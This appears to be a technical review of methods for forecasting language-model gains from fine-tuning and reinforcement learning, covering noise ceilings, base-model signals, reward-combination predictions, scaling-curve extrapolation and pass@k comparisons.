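The timing of this crossing would have been difficult to predict. Putting the two first scores and the slopes into the crossing formula gives about step 2,450, more than three times the actual step. The first scores are noisy, and the fitted lines do not have to pass through them. If the starting difference were three points smaller, the formula would give about step 660. The difference appears in an exponent, so small errors in it cause large errors in the predicted step.

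The same line fits poorly for a model that starts near zero. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero at the first three checkpoints and reached 8.76 by step 1,922. 801-30B-A3B went from 26.95 to 43.37 over a similar period. Its advantage may come from its pre-training, which included records of AI agents completing software tasks.

These slopes come from completed fine-tuning runs, so they explain how one model overtook another but do not test a forecast made beforehand. The published comparison also covers only two models and two tasks, but it shows that a single test early in SFT can rank two models in the wrong order.

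### Eighteen runs on two base models

A developer may also want to know which problems a model will improve on. Duan studied this with eight post-training runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill) and ten on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Qwen-Math). Duan trained two of the resulting models, and other groups had released the rest. The main analysis uses mathematics problems that a base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. There were 156 such problems for R1-Distill and 249 for Qwen-Math.

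#### How the noise ceiling works

If a signal predicts gains poorly, either the signal is weak or the gains are largely unpredictable. Duan separates these possibilities by checking how well the runs agree with one another:

1. Split the runs on one base model into two halves and average each problem's gain within each half.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of averages, and repeat this for every possible split. Call the mean correlation r.
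3. Estimate the reliability of the average over all the runs. For an even number of runs, this is R = 2r / (1 + r).
4. Take the square root of R. This is the noise ceiling.

If the halves correlate at 0.68, R is 1.36/1.68, or 0.81, and the ceiling is the square root of R, or 0.90. The ceiling is higher than 0.68 partly because the average over all runs is less noisy than the average over half of them. The square root is needed because both halves contain noise, whereas a perfect predictor of the shared pattern would contain none.

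A signal whose correlation with the average gains is ρ explains ρ²/R of the explainable variance. With R at 0.81, a signal with a correlation of 0.45 explains 25% of that variance.

For runs from independent groups, the ceilings were 0.89 on R1-Distill and 0.90 on Qwen-Math. Largely the same problems therefore improved across the runs, even though the groups used different data and algorithms. The overlap was just as strong on problems from competitions held in 2025 and 2026.

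However, this ceiling applies to the average of several runs, and a developer usually plans only one. The shared pattern accounted for only 28% of the variance in a single run's gains on R1-Distill and 36% on Qwen-Math. Sampling noise accounted for another 5% and 7%, respectively, and the rest was specific to the run. Even a perfect forecast of the shared pattern would therefore correlate with a single run's gains at only about 0.53 (√0.28) on R1-Distill and 0.60 (√0.36) on Qwen-Math.

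Some of the agreement also came from the calculation. Each run's gain is its success rate minus the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so a chance error in that estimate shifts all the gains together. When Duan used separate samples of the base model for the two sides of each comparison, the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84.

#### Signals available before training

Duan then tested measurements that a developer could make in advance. Some of them require a correct solution, so Duan used a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, to generate solutions and measured the probability that the base model assigned to each token. The table shows how the measurements correlated with the average gain on the problems that the larger model solved.

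| Signal | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Number of tokens outside the base model's 16 most likely | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined in a linear model | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

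The best of these forecasts captured only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance in gains, about half of what they captured for final accuracy. Combining the signals did not help, so they probably contain much of the same information. The number of unlikely tokens was one of the best predictors for one base model, R1-Distill, but almost useless for another, Qwen-Math.

Grouping the problems by difficulty makes the difference between predicting final accuracy and predicting gain even clearer. On problems that R1-Distill already solved more than half the time, its success rate before training correlated with final accuracy at 0.90 and with gain at −0.79. On problems it rarely solved, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.14. Success rate predicted final accuracy in both groups, but it predicted gain well only on the easier problems, where higher success rates went with smaller gains because there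 was little room left to improve.

Qwen-Math often stopped without giving a final answer in the required form, which could have distorted its results. RL corrected this, so scores rose even on problems where the model's mathematics may not have improved. Duan therefore excluded problems on which more than a quarter of the base model's attempts lacked a final answer. With those problems included, the shared pattern accounted for 87% of the variance in a single run's gains instead of 36%. Counting these format corrections as improved reasoning would make gains look far more predictable than they are.

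#### Using an existing checkpoint

If separate runs improve on similar problems, an earlier run should help predict the next one. Duan held out each run in turn and compared its gains with those of a single checkpoint from another group.

| Predictor of a new run's gains | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| One existing checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
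| Larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The existing checkpoint was a better predictor than the best signal from the base model for 17 of the 18 runs. With separate samples of the base model, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. It was still the best predictor, but by only 0.09 on R1-Distill and 0.07 on Qwen-Math.

This method needs an earlier post-training run on the same base model. A run on a different base model may be of little use, because the gains on R1-Distill and Qwen-Math had a correlation of only 0.25. Noise explains little of this low figure, since the ceilings on the same problems were 0.90 and 0.91. Answer length may explain part of the difference, as R1-Distill could write more than 31,000 tokens and Qwen-Math only about 3,000.

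Descriptions of the problems did not help with forecasting either. Another language model labelled each problem by topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and several other features. For R1-Distill, a forecast based on all these labels captured only 0.02 of the explainable variance. The useful information seems to be how a particular base model behaves on a problem. The evidence is limited to competition mathematics and to small models that had mostly trained with RL on mathematics.

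### Judging answers before being able to write them

Choosing among base models before post-training requires a test of the base models themselves. Li and colleagues developed RuDE for models that cannot yet follow instructions well enough to take an open-ended test. It measures how well a base model can tell a good answer from a flawed one. They reason that a model that already favours good answers needs to change less during post-training to produce them.

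A language model writes each pair of answers in the test. The first answer meets every item on a detailed list of requirements. The second is about the same length but breaks one or more chosen requirements and meets the rest. In a medical example, it might recommend the wrong drug during a cardiac arrest. Another model checks both answers and sends them back for correction if necessary. The test has 28,683 pairs, covering medical advice, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. People who reviewed 100 of the pairs agreed with 92% of the labels.

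Li and colleagues tested 16 base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Across these models, RuDE accuracy had correlations above 0.9 with the scores of the instruction-tuned versions on the corresponding open-ended tests. Multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with results on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

#### What the correlations measure

The correlations are with final scores, so they don't directly measure how much each model gained. The models also span a 250-fold range of sizes, and ranking all 16 by published parameter count gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average RuDE accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. If larger models also do better after post-training, much of RuDE's high correlation could come from tracking size. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because multiple-choice scores also tend to rise with size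 but predicted HealthBench results poorly. A more demanding test would compare RuDE with a forecast based on size alone, or use base models of similar size.

The models also differed in their post-training. The instruction-tuned versions appear to be the companies' own releases, and each company has its own data and methods. A company that can afford a very large base model can probably also afford more post-training, which would raise the correlation without helping a developer predict how a given base model would perform under a fixed recipe.

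Li and colleagues' choice of pairs may strengthen the link with size. They rejected a simpler method of making flawed answers partly because it gave similar scores, 79.2% and 80.6%, to Qwen3 base models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. That objection is sensible if the larger model has more potential, but the test was meant to measure that.

Guessing between two answers should give 50% accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4%. In a rejected version of the test, which used a model's best and worst ordinary answers, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was right only 7% to 12% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, but difficulty alone would lower accuracy only to about 50%. Either the models tended to prefer the worse answer, or some responses were marked wrong for another reason, such as failing to make a clear choice. RuDE may therefore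 partly measure whether a base model can handle a question with two options.

#### A test with the same RL

Li and colleagues also trained three of the base models with the same RL on HealthBench, which removes the differences in post-training. RuDE accuracy on medical pairs was 63.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, 53.9% for Qwen3-4B and 40.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models finished in the same order after 200 training steps, whereas ranking them by size would have put Qwen3-4B last.

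Three models in random order would match a given ranking one time in six, so this is weak support for RuDE. Qwen3-4B is also from a newer generation than the other two, so a forecaster might have guessed that newer pre-training would make up for its smaller size. Li and colleagues regard a high RuDE score as necessary but not sufficient, since a model may recognize a good answer without being able to write one.

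### Predicting RL from models trained on other rewards

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines the models from several finished RL runs on one base model to approximate the model that RL with a new reward would produce. Like the forecasts from existing checkpoints in Duan's study, this method relies on earlier training of the same base model, but it predicts the new model's outputs as well as its score.

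The method builds on a common form of RL that rewards a model for good responses and penalizes it for moving far from the starting model. With perfect optimization, the probability of a response after training is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rewards therefore add in the exponent. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the logarithm of the change in each response's probability is the same weighted sum of the old changes, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

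Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses. One earlier run raised the odds of the first response to 9 to 1, and another raised them to 4 to 1. If the new reward is the average of the two old rewards, the predicted odds of the first response are √(9 × 4), or 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86.

A new reward is often not a known sum of old ones. In that case, Hamidieh and colleagues score a small set of sample responses with the new reward and use regression to find the weights. They then test the fit on responses left out of the regression. The R², which they call coverage, indicates whether the earlier models contain the changes needed for the new reward. The developer can calculate it before generating anything with the combined model.

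#### Combined and new rewards

The researchers checked the predictions by actually running RL on the new rewards. They measured the share of the gain that the combined model recovered:

(combined model's reward − starting model's reward) / (RL model's reward − starting model's reward).

A value of 1 means the forecast matched RL's gain, and 0 means it did no better than predicting no change. All the models share a starting point, so a good forecast of a model's level is also a good forecast of its gain, unlike in comparisons of different base models.

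Predictions were good for combinations of familiar rewards. In a mathematics experiment that rewarded correctness and response length, predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the RL model's, and predicted average length was within 15 tokens. The best single earlier model was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. When the rewards were several learned measures of response quality, the combined models typically recovered 78% to 108% of the gain. With simple rewards computed from the text, such as formality or sentence length, the researchers had to strengthen the combined change to get similar results.

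To test predictions for new rewards, they predicted each of 50 earlier models from the others. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and also ended no closer to the RL model's behaviour than the starting model was. Of the 23 predictions with higher coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. Coverage therefore helped to show which predictions to trust, but its scale varied. In another set of models, predictions recovered more than half of the gain even though coverage was near zero.

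Unexpectedly, the weight changes in 20 models trained on different rewards were almost unrelated, while the changes in response probabilities had much more in common and varied in only about half as many independent ways as the rewards. Different rewards seem to have made the starting model do more of a limited number of things, which may explain why the method works for rewards that are not sums of old ones. This interpretation also fits Duan's finding that separate runs improve performance on many of the same problems.

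#### Conditions for the forecast

Hamidieh and colleagues used models with 0.6 billion or 1.7 billion parameters in their language experiments, and have not tested larger models or longer RL. They also kept the training prompts the same and changed only the reward, so the method may not predict the effect of new training problems. The formula above does not describe RL runs that have no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which include many runs for reasoning.

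Coverage can also miss a rare way of exploiting a reward. A response that earns a very high score but never appears among the samples has no effect on the regression. RL could still find that response and make it common, which the forecast would not have predicted.

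## Forecasts made by extending a training curve

A forecaster can plot a curve from the test scores of several checkpoints, or of several models of increasing size, but not from a single score. The forecaster can then fit a formula to the curve and use it to predict the score after more training.

Some researchers extend the curve of a single training run to predict how the same model will score later. Others train a series of models in the same way with increasing amounts of compute and predict the score of a larger model. Accurate predictions from a series are less direct evidence about further training, because the larger model differs in size as well as in amount of training.

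### Why loss is easier to extend than accuracy

Pre-training loss, the logarithm of perplexity, usually falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives a common formula for it:

loss = L∞ + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large both became. A developer estimates the constants from small runs and then calculates the loss of a large one. An error in L∞ can distort the estimates of α and β, so a close fit to the small runs is not enough. The developer should also check the formula against larger runs left out of the fit.

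Accuracy is harder to extend, partly because it gives no credit for progress towards a correct answer. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if the model gets 20 tokens in a row right, and it has the same chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
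| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 67% |

The loss falls substantially between the first two rows, but both models would score close to zero on a test of 100 questions. Someone who saw only those two scores would have little reason to expect the later rise.

A smoother measure of success does not always remove the jump. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answers on two multiple-choice tests and still found a stretch with no improvement followed by a rise.

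Many forecasters therefore predict loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 did this with a task-specific loss, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already predicted task performance using 1,000 times less compute than the final model. But the smaller models had already begun to show the abilities being forecast.

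### How often accuracy follows a simple trend

The step from loss to accuracy is the less reliable one. In the best cases, accuracy follows a formula such as

accuracy = a × exp(c × loss) + b,

which becomes a straight line once the forecaster transforms the loss. Lourie and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing results on 46 tasks and found it in only 18, or 39%. On the others, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, the results were very noisy, there was no trend at all, or accuracy stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

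The 39% is the share of tasks whose results fit a simple formula, so it does not measure how often a forecast would have missed. A forecast could fail on one of those tasks if the trend later changed, and a different formula might fit some of the other 28. All 46 sets of results come from one earlier project, although it used well-known tasks and training data.

The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which collection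 looked better.

Ten tasks appeared in two separate projects, and the trends on three of them differed clearly. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster should therefore check the trend on the exact test and type of model being forecast, using models that differ enough to reveal it.

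### Predicting when an ability will appear

If every model in a series scores at chance, the accuracy curve is flat and cannot show when scores will start to rise. Snell and colleagues found that they could still get information from such models by fine-tuning them on the task. Fine-tuning makes weaker models score above chance, and with more fine-tuning examples, this happens earlier in pre-training.

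They describe performance with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. With D fine-tuning examples, this point is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The forecaster fits all the constants at once to the results of many fine-tuning runs. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

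Suppose the rise begins at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 100. If α is 1, each tenfold cut in data lowers E by 0.1, and the forecast for a prompt with 10 examples is 1.9. A model must reach that loss before it can do the task from the prompt alone.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests, and checked it against the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. They counted a forecast as a success if it was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the true value of E. When they fitted the law to all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the method succeeded on all four tests.

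They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast could have succeeded. The table compares the compute used to train the strongest checkpoint in the fit with the compute used to train the first checkpoint past the true point.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
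| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still weaker checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast failed narrowly even though forecasts from both weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded. The figure of 3.9 is based on the earliest success and does not reflect this later failure. The researchers also compared alternative formulas on the same four tests, so the forecasts may be somewhat less accurate on a new test.

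An error of 0.1 nats can represent a lot of training. For LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as large, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta did not release a larger LLaMA 2.

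The method also predicts only when scores will rise above chance, not how high they will go. To predict when a model will reach 55 points, a safety evaluator would need a further forecast of how quickly scores rise once they are above chance.

### Making a test easier

Later work has tried to predict the score itself. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier instead of fine-tuning the model. They may show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token the tested model writes. Even weak models then score above zero, and the researchers can measure how accuracy changes with hint size and model scale.

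Leaving out limits for very low and very high scores, their formula is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))),

where C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size and H is the amount of help. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, a hint of 0.5 adds as much as a 1.5-point rise in C, or about 32 times the compute. The forecaster fits the formula to small models with many levels of help, then sets H to zero to predict how a larger model will do on the original test.

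In one test, the researchers fitted this law to models pre-trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Their prediction for a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute was within 3 percentage points of its actual GSM8K score of 25.9%. The prediction from a standard fit to accuracy without hints was 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

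These forecasts are much longer than those of Snell and colleagues, but the tests, models and measures of success differ, so the two are not directly comparable. The 3-point result also used a stronger model that could see the solutions, which a forecaster might not have for a task at the limit of current ability. The main comparison left out model families in which every model scored zero on the original test, so the results provide little evidence about abilities that even the largest model in a family lacks.

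### Predicting accuracy from an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still recognize the next step in a solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to build measures that are as smooth as loss but specific to a task. They give a model an expert's correct or mostly correct solution and record how it predicts each token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones and how spread out its predictions are. They average each of ten such measurements across the tokens using eight different sets of weights, which gives 80 proxy metrics.

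To forecast a metric later in training, they fit the curve

proxy = a − b × t^(−c),

where t is the number of training steps and a is the value that the curve approaches. They choose a metric by fitting each one to the first half of the available checkpoints and testing it on the second half. They then refit the chosen metric to all of those checkpoints and predict its value at a later one.

Forecasts for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, extended the proxy metric to about four times the pre-training compute. Their average error across six reasoning benchmarks was 3% of the metric's range during training. Later forecasts extended the metric to nearly twice the post-training compute on five benchmarks, with an average error of 3.8%. These are errors in the proxy, not in benchmark scores. If a proxy ranged from 0.50 to 0.70, an error of 3% would be 0.006. On the post-training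 checkpoints, the proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy, so they ranked the checkpoints well but did not give their scores.

In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy on ten mostly easier multiple-choice tests. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of pre-training to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points when they forecast from a proxy, 5.9 from ordinary loss and 5.5 from compute. On HellaSwag, all three methods fitted the early checkpoints well, but the forecast from loss was off by 9.4 points and the one from the proxy by 0.3.

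The proxy gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests. On two others, both science tests, its error was much larger than that of the best alternative, at 4.9 points compared with 0.1 on ARC Easy and 6.9 compared with almost zero on OpenBookQA. Each error comes from one final checkpoint, so a method could do well on a single test by luck. The average across tests is better evidence, but it comes from only one model. On the harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues forecast only the proxy, so they have not shown that they can predict accuracy there.

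They also used very small models to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best one-billion-parameter models. With about one hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute, a proxy put more than 85% of dataset pairs in the right order. Matching that result with ordinary test scores would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy used. The proxies therefore become informative before accuracy does, although ordering datasets is easier than predicting scores.

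### Curves for reinforcement learning

Earlier, the *No Second Run* team used a straight line in the logarithm of the data to describe scores during SFT. For RL, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the score after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the limit the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. The formula predicts both the score and its gain over R₀.

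To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and measured its average success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 or so, when progress often follows a different pattern. The fitted limit was 0.645, and scores in the second half of the run closely followed the prediction. A fit to a larger model's first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted its scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

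The choice of formula greatly affected the predicted limit. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, which is common in pre-training forecasts, to the same 50,000 hours, the limit was 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered it to 0.74, while the original curve's limit stayed at 0.645. Three separate runs with the same recipe gave limits that varied by at most 0.015, and the researchers suggest allowing an error of 0.02 either way.

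The successful forecast covered only a small part of the model's improvement, even though compute doubled. The published fit for this run has a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.70. By that curve, the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and would have made 98% after 100,000. Since a success rate cannot start below zero, the predicted improvement over the second 50,000 hours was at most about three percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been off by about that much or less. This run is therefore good evidence that the curve can show when a model is approaching its limit, but weaker evidence that it can predict a large gain.

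#### When a slower run overtakes a faster one

A run that is behind early can finish ahead if it has a higher limit. Suppose two runs start at 0.20 and have an exponent of 1. Run X has a limit of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 units of compute, while Run Y has a limit of 0.70 and a midpoint of 4,000.

| Compute | Run X | Run Y |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3,500 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
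| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 64,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

At 1,000 units, Run X scores 0.35 and has made half of its eventual gain of 0.30. Run Y scores 0.30 but has made only a fifth of its eventual gain of 0.50. By 16,000 units, Run X has almost no improvement left and trails Run Y by 12 points. A developer who chose by score alone at 1,000 units would pick Run X, which is the wrong run for a large budget.

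When both exponents are 1 and the starting scores are equal, the runs cross at

C = (g_X × m_Y − g_Y × m_X) / (g_Y − g_X),

where g is a run's eventual gain and m is its midpoint. Here that is (0.3 × 4,000 − 0.5 × 1,000) / 0.2, or 3,500. If the limits were 0.52 and 0.68 instead, each only 0.02 from its original value, the crossing would move to 5,000. With limits of 0.48 and 0.72, it would be at 2,500. Even a fairly accurate fit may therefore say more about which run will win than about when it will take the lead.

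Khatri and colleagues report two real training runs with this pattern. When the model could write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but eventually did better. The midpoint rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, and the limit rose from 0.610 to 0.645. The difference between the limits is larger than the suggested margin of error for either one, and scores from the 32,000-token run followed the forecast.

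#### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

The limit is hard to estimate before a run gets close to it. Run Z, for example, also starts at 0.20 with an exponent of 1, but has a limit of 0.50 and a midpoint of 2,000. Up to 1,000 units, its score stays within half a percentage point of Run Y's. At 16,000 units, Run Z scores 0.47 and Run Y scores 0.60. With ordinary sampling noise, a forecaster could not tell from the first 1,000 units which curve a run was following.

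In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with language models trained to play chess. Most of their RL runs ended well before scores plateaued, so they could not reliably estimate where scores would level off. Instead, they approximated the middle of the curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, the same kind of line that *No Second Run* uses for SFT data.

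A line extended from a training curve is accurate only over a limited range. A line that matches the slope of Run Y at its midpoint gives 0.62 at 16,000 units, close to the true 0.60. At 64,000 units it gives 0.80, but the true score is 0.67. At 400,000 units it exceeds a perfect score.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas on two RL runs from the same 14-billion-parameter base model. One run used mathematics problems, and the other also included some programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps and extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted those first steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99.

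After step 200, the straight line was closer for the mathematics run, but the curve that levels off was closer for the mixed run on several tests and on average. A forecaster could not have known which one to use from the quality of the early fit. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically, for a simplified model of RL, that both formulas can closely match the same short stretch of training. A fitted limit is therefore weak evidence that a model has that limit, unless the run is long enough to show the curve bending towards it.

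Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and averages over many tests, but less so for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, where performance is probably easier to forecast. Forecasts of how mathematics training will affect other skills are likely to have larger errors than theirs.

#### Predicting the slope before RL begins

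The chess study also addresses whether a model's gains from RL can be predicted before RL begins. Shen and colleagues pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then applied SFT and ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every correct move. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, pre-training loss predicted pass@1 well at a given amount of RL compute. The slope of the RL line rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens.

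Models with more pre-training therefore reached higher scores and also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This reverses the common pattern in which models that start higher gain less. One likely reason is that the chess models were still far from the top of the test, so the better ones had room to improve. The results of Bansal and colleagues are compatible with the chess results, since their larger model started higher but had the same amount of pre-training as the smaller one, and gained no more from RL.

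The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter language model that Shen and colleagues trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Checkpoints with more pre-training scored higher at the same RL compute and improved faster. This is one of the few results that link a measurement before RL to the size of the gain. But the evidence outside chess comes from one small model, and more pre-training can also lead to worse results after fine-tuning, as it did with OLMo-1B.

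### What a fit cannot foresee

A fitted curve describes a particular training recipe, and a small technical change to the recipe can move the curve's limit. Khatri and colleagues raised one recipe's fitted limit from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which reduced the mismatch described earlier between the generating and training programs. A developer who had fitted the old curve perfectly could still have underestimated the model's achievable performance by nine points.

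New data can have a similar effect. A forecast that extended the first plateau in 801-30B-A3B's base score would have missed the rise that came after the data and settings changed. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, adding about 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems changed which formula gave the better forecast.

A run can also become unstable and get worse, which none of these RL curves allows for. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, an early recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a version of GRPO after about 6,000. With another training rule, scores suddenly dropped partway through several runs. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one. Their accurate forecasts apply to recipes that stayed stable, and a developer using a new recipe does not know in advance whether it will stay stable.

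Some signs that a forecast may fail do not appear in the scores. Khatri and colleagues found that training typically became unstable when the model ran out of space before finishing 10% to 15% of its answers. In their stable 8-billion-parameter runs at the same batch size, this rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. A developer who also tracks this rate may be able to stop trusting the forecast before the score starts to fall.

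## Sampling studies: whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A model may score higher after RL because it has gained new abilities or because it uses existing ones more reliably. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by sampling many attempts at the same problems before and after training. If RL only makes a model do more often what it already does occasionally, forecasters could find the highest score RL could reach before training begins by drawing enough samples from the base model.

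### Three readings of a gain

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems in one attempt, and 50% after RL. The first test may have under-measured the model, perhaps because the prompt was unclear or a token limit cut its answers short. Or the model may already have been able to solve the extra problems in rare attempts, and training made those successes common. Or training may have produced new solutions that the model would almost never have written before.

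Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that helps to separate these readings. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". The background conditions include the prompt and the method of sampling answers, while the model itself is only its architecture and weights. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which does not imply that the model has a will.

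Changing the question is one way to check this. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34, it should answer 58 when 23 is replaced with 24, and still answer 57 when the question is only reworded. A model told to answer 57 to every question would get the original question right but fail this check.

By this definition, a model that the first test under-measured already had the capability before further training, because a better prompt or a longer limit would have made the same weights succeed reliably. If a model solved a problem only once in a hundred attempts, it did not have the capability unless some other prompt would have made it reliable. Harding and Sharadin show why reliability matters with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any correct answer, but it would be odd to say that it can do mathematics. Training that makes a rare success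 common therefore gives a model a new capability in their sense, even if the model could have written the same solution before. Some of the disagreement over whether RL adds abilities is about whether "ability" means reliable or merely possible success.

The definition is harder to apply to a system that samples 256 answers and keeps one that passes an automatic check. Harding and Sharadin treat sampling as a background condition, which suggests that the model has the capability, but they also say that very complex machinery around a network may amount to a new model. The practical importance of the check is clearer, since without one, such as a good set of tests, a programmer has no way to pick out the one working program among 256.

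*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by the model's chance of solving them, with one threshold just above zero and a higher one for reliable success. Problems between the two are at the frontier of what the model can learn. Training that makes a rare success common moves a problem over the higher threshold, while a new ability involves a problem that started below the lower one. Correcting a score that understated the model's ability doesn't move a problem over either threshold, because the model's actual chance of solving it hasn't changed.

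### Comparing pass@k before and after RL

Researchers usually test whether RL has added abilities by comparing a model's pass@k before and after RL as k grows. Training that raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k is called sharpening, and training that raises both is called expansion.

Suppose that, on each attempt, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 70 problems in a set of 100, and it never solves the other 30. After RL, it has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 problems in the set and never solves the other 40.

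| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 30% |
| 4 | 24% | 56% |
| 16 | 57% | 60% |
| 64 | 70% | 60% |

The RL model does much better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 19 attempts. RL has made the model more reliable on most problems, but the model can no longer solve ten others.

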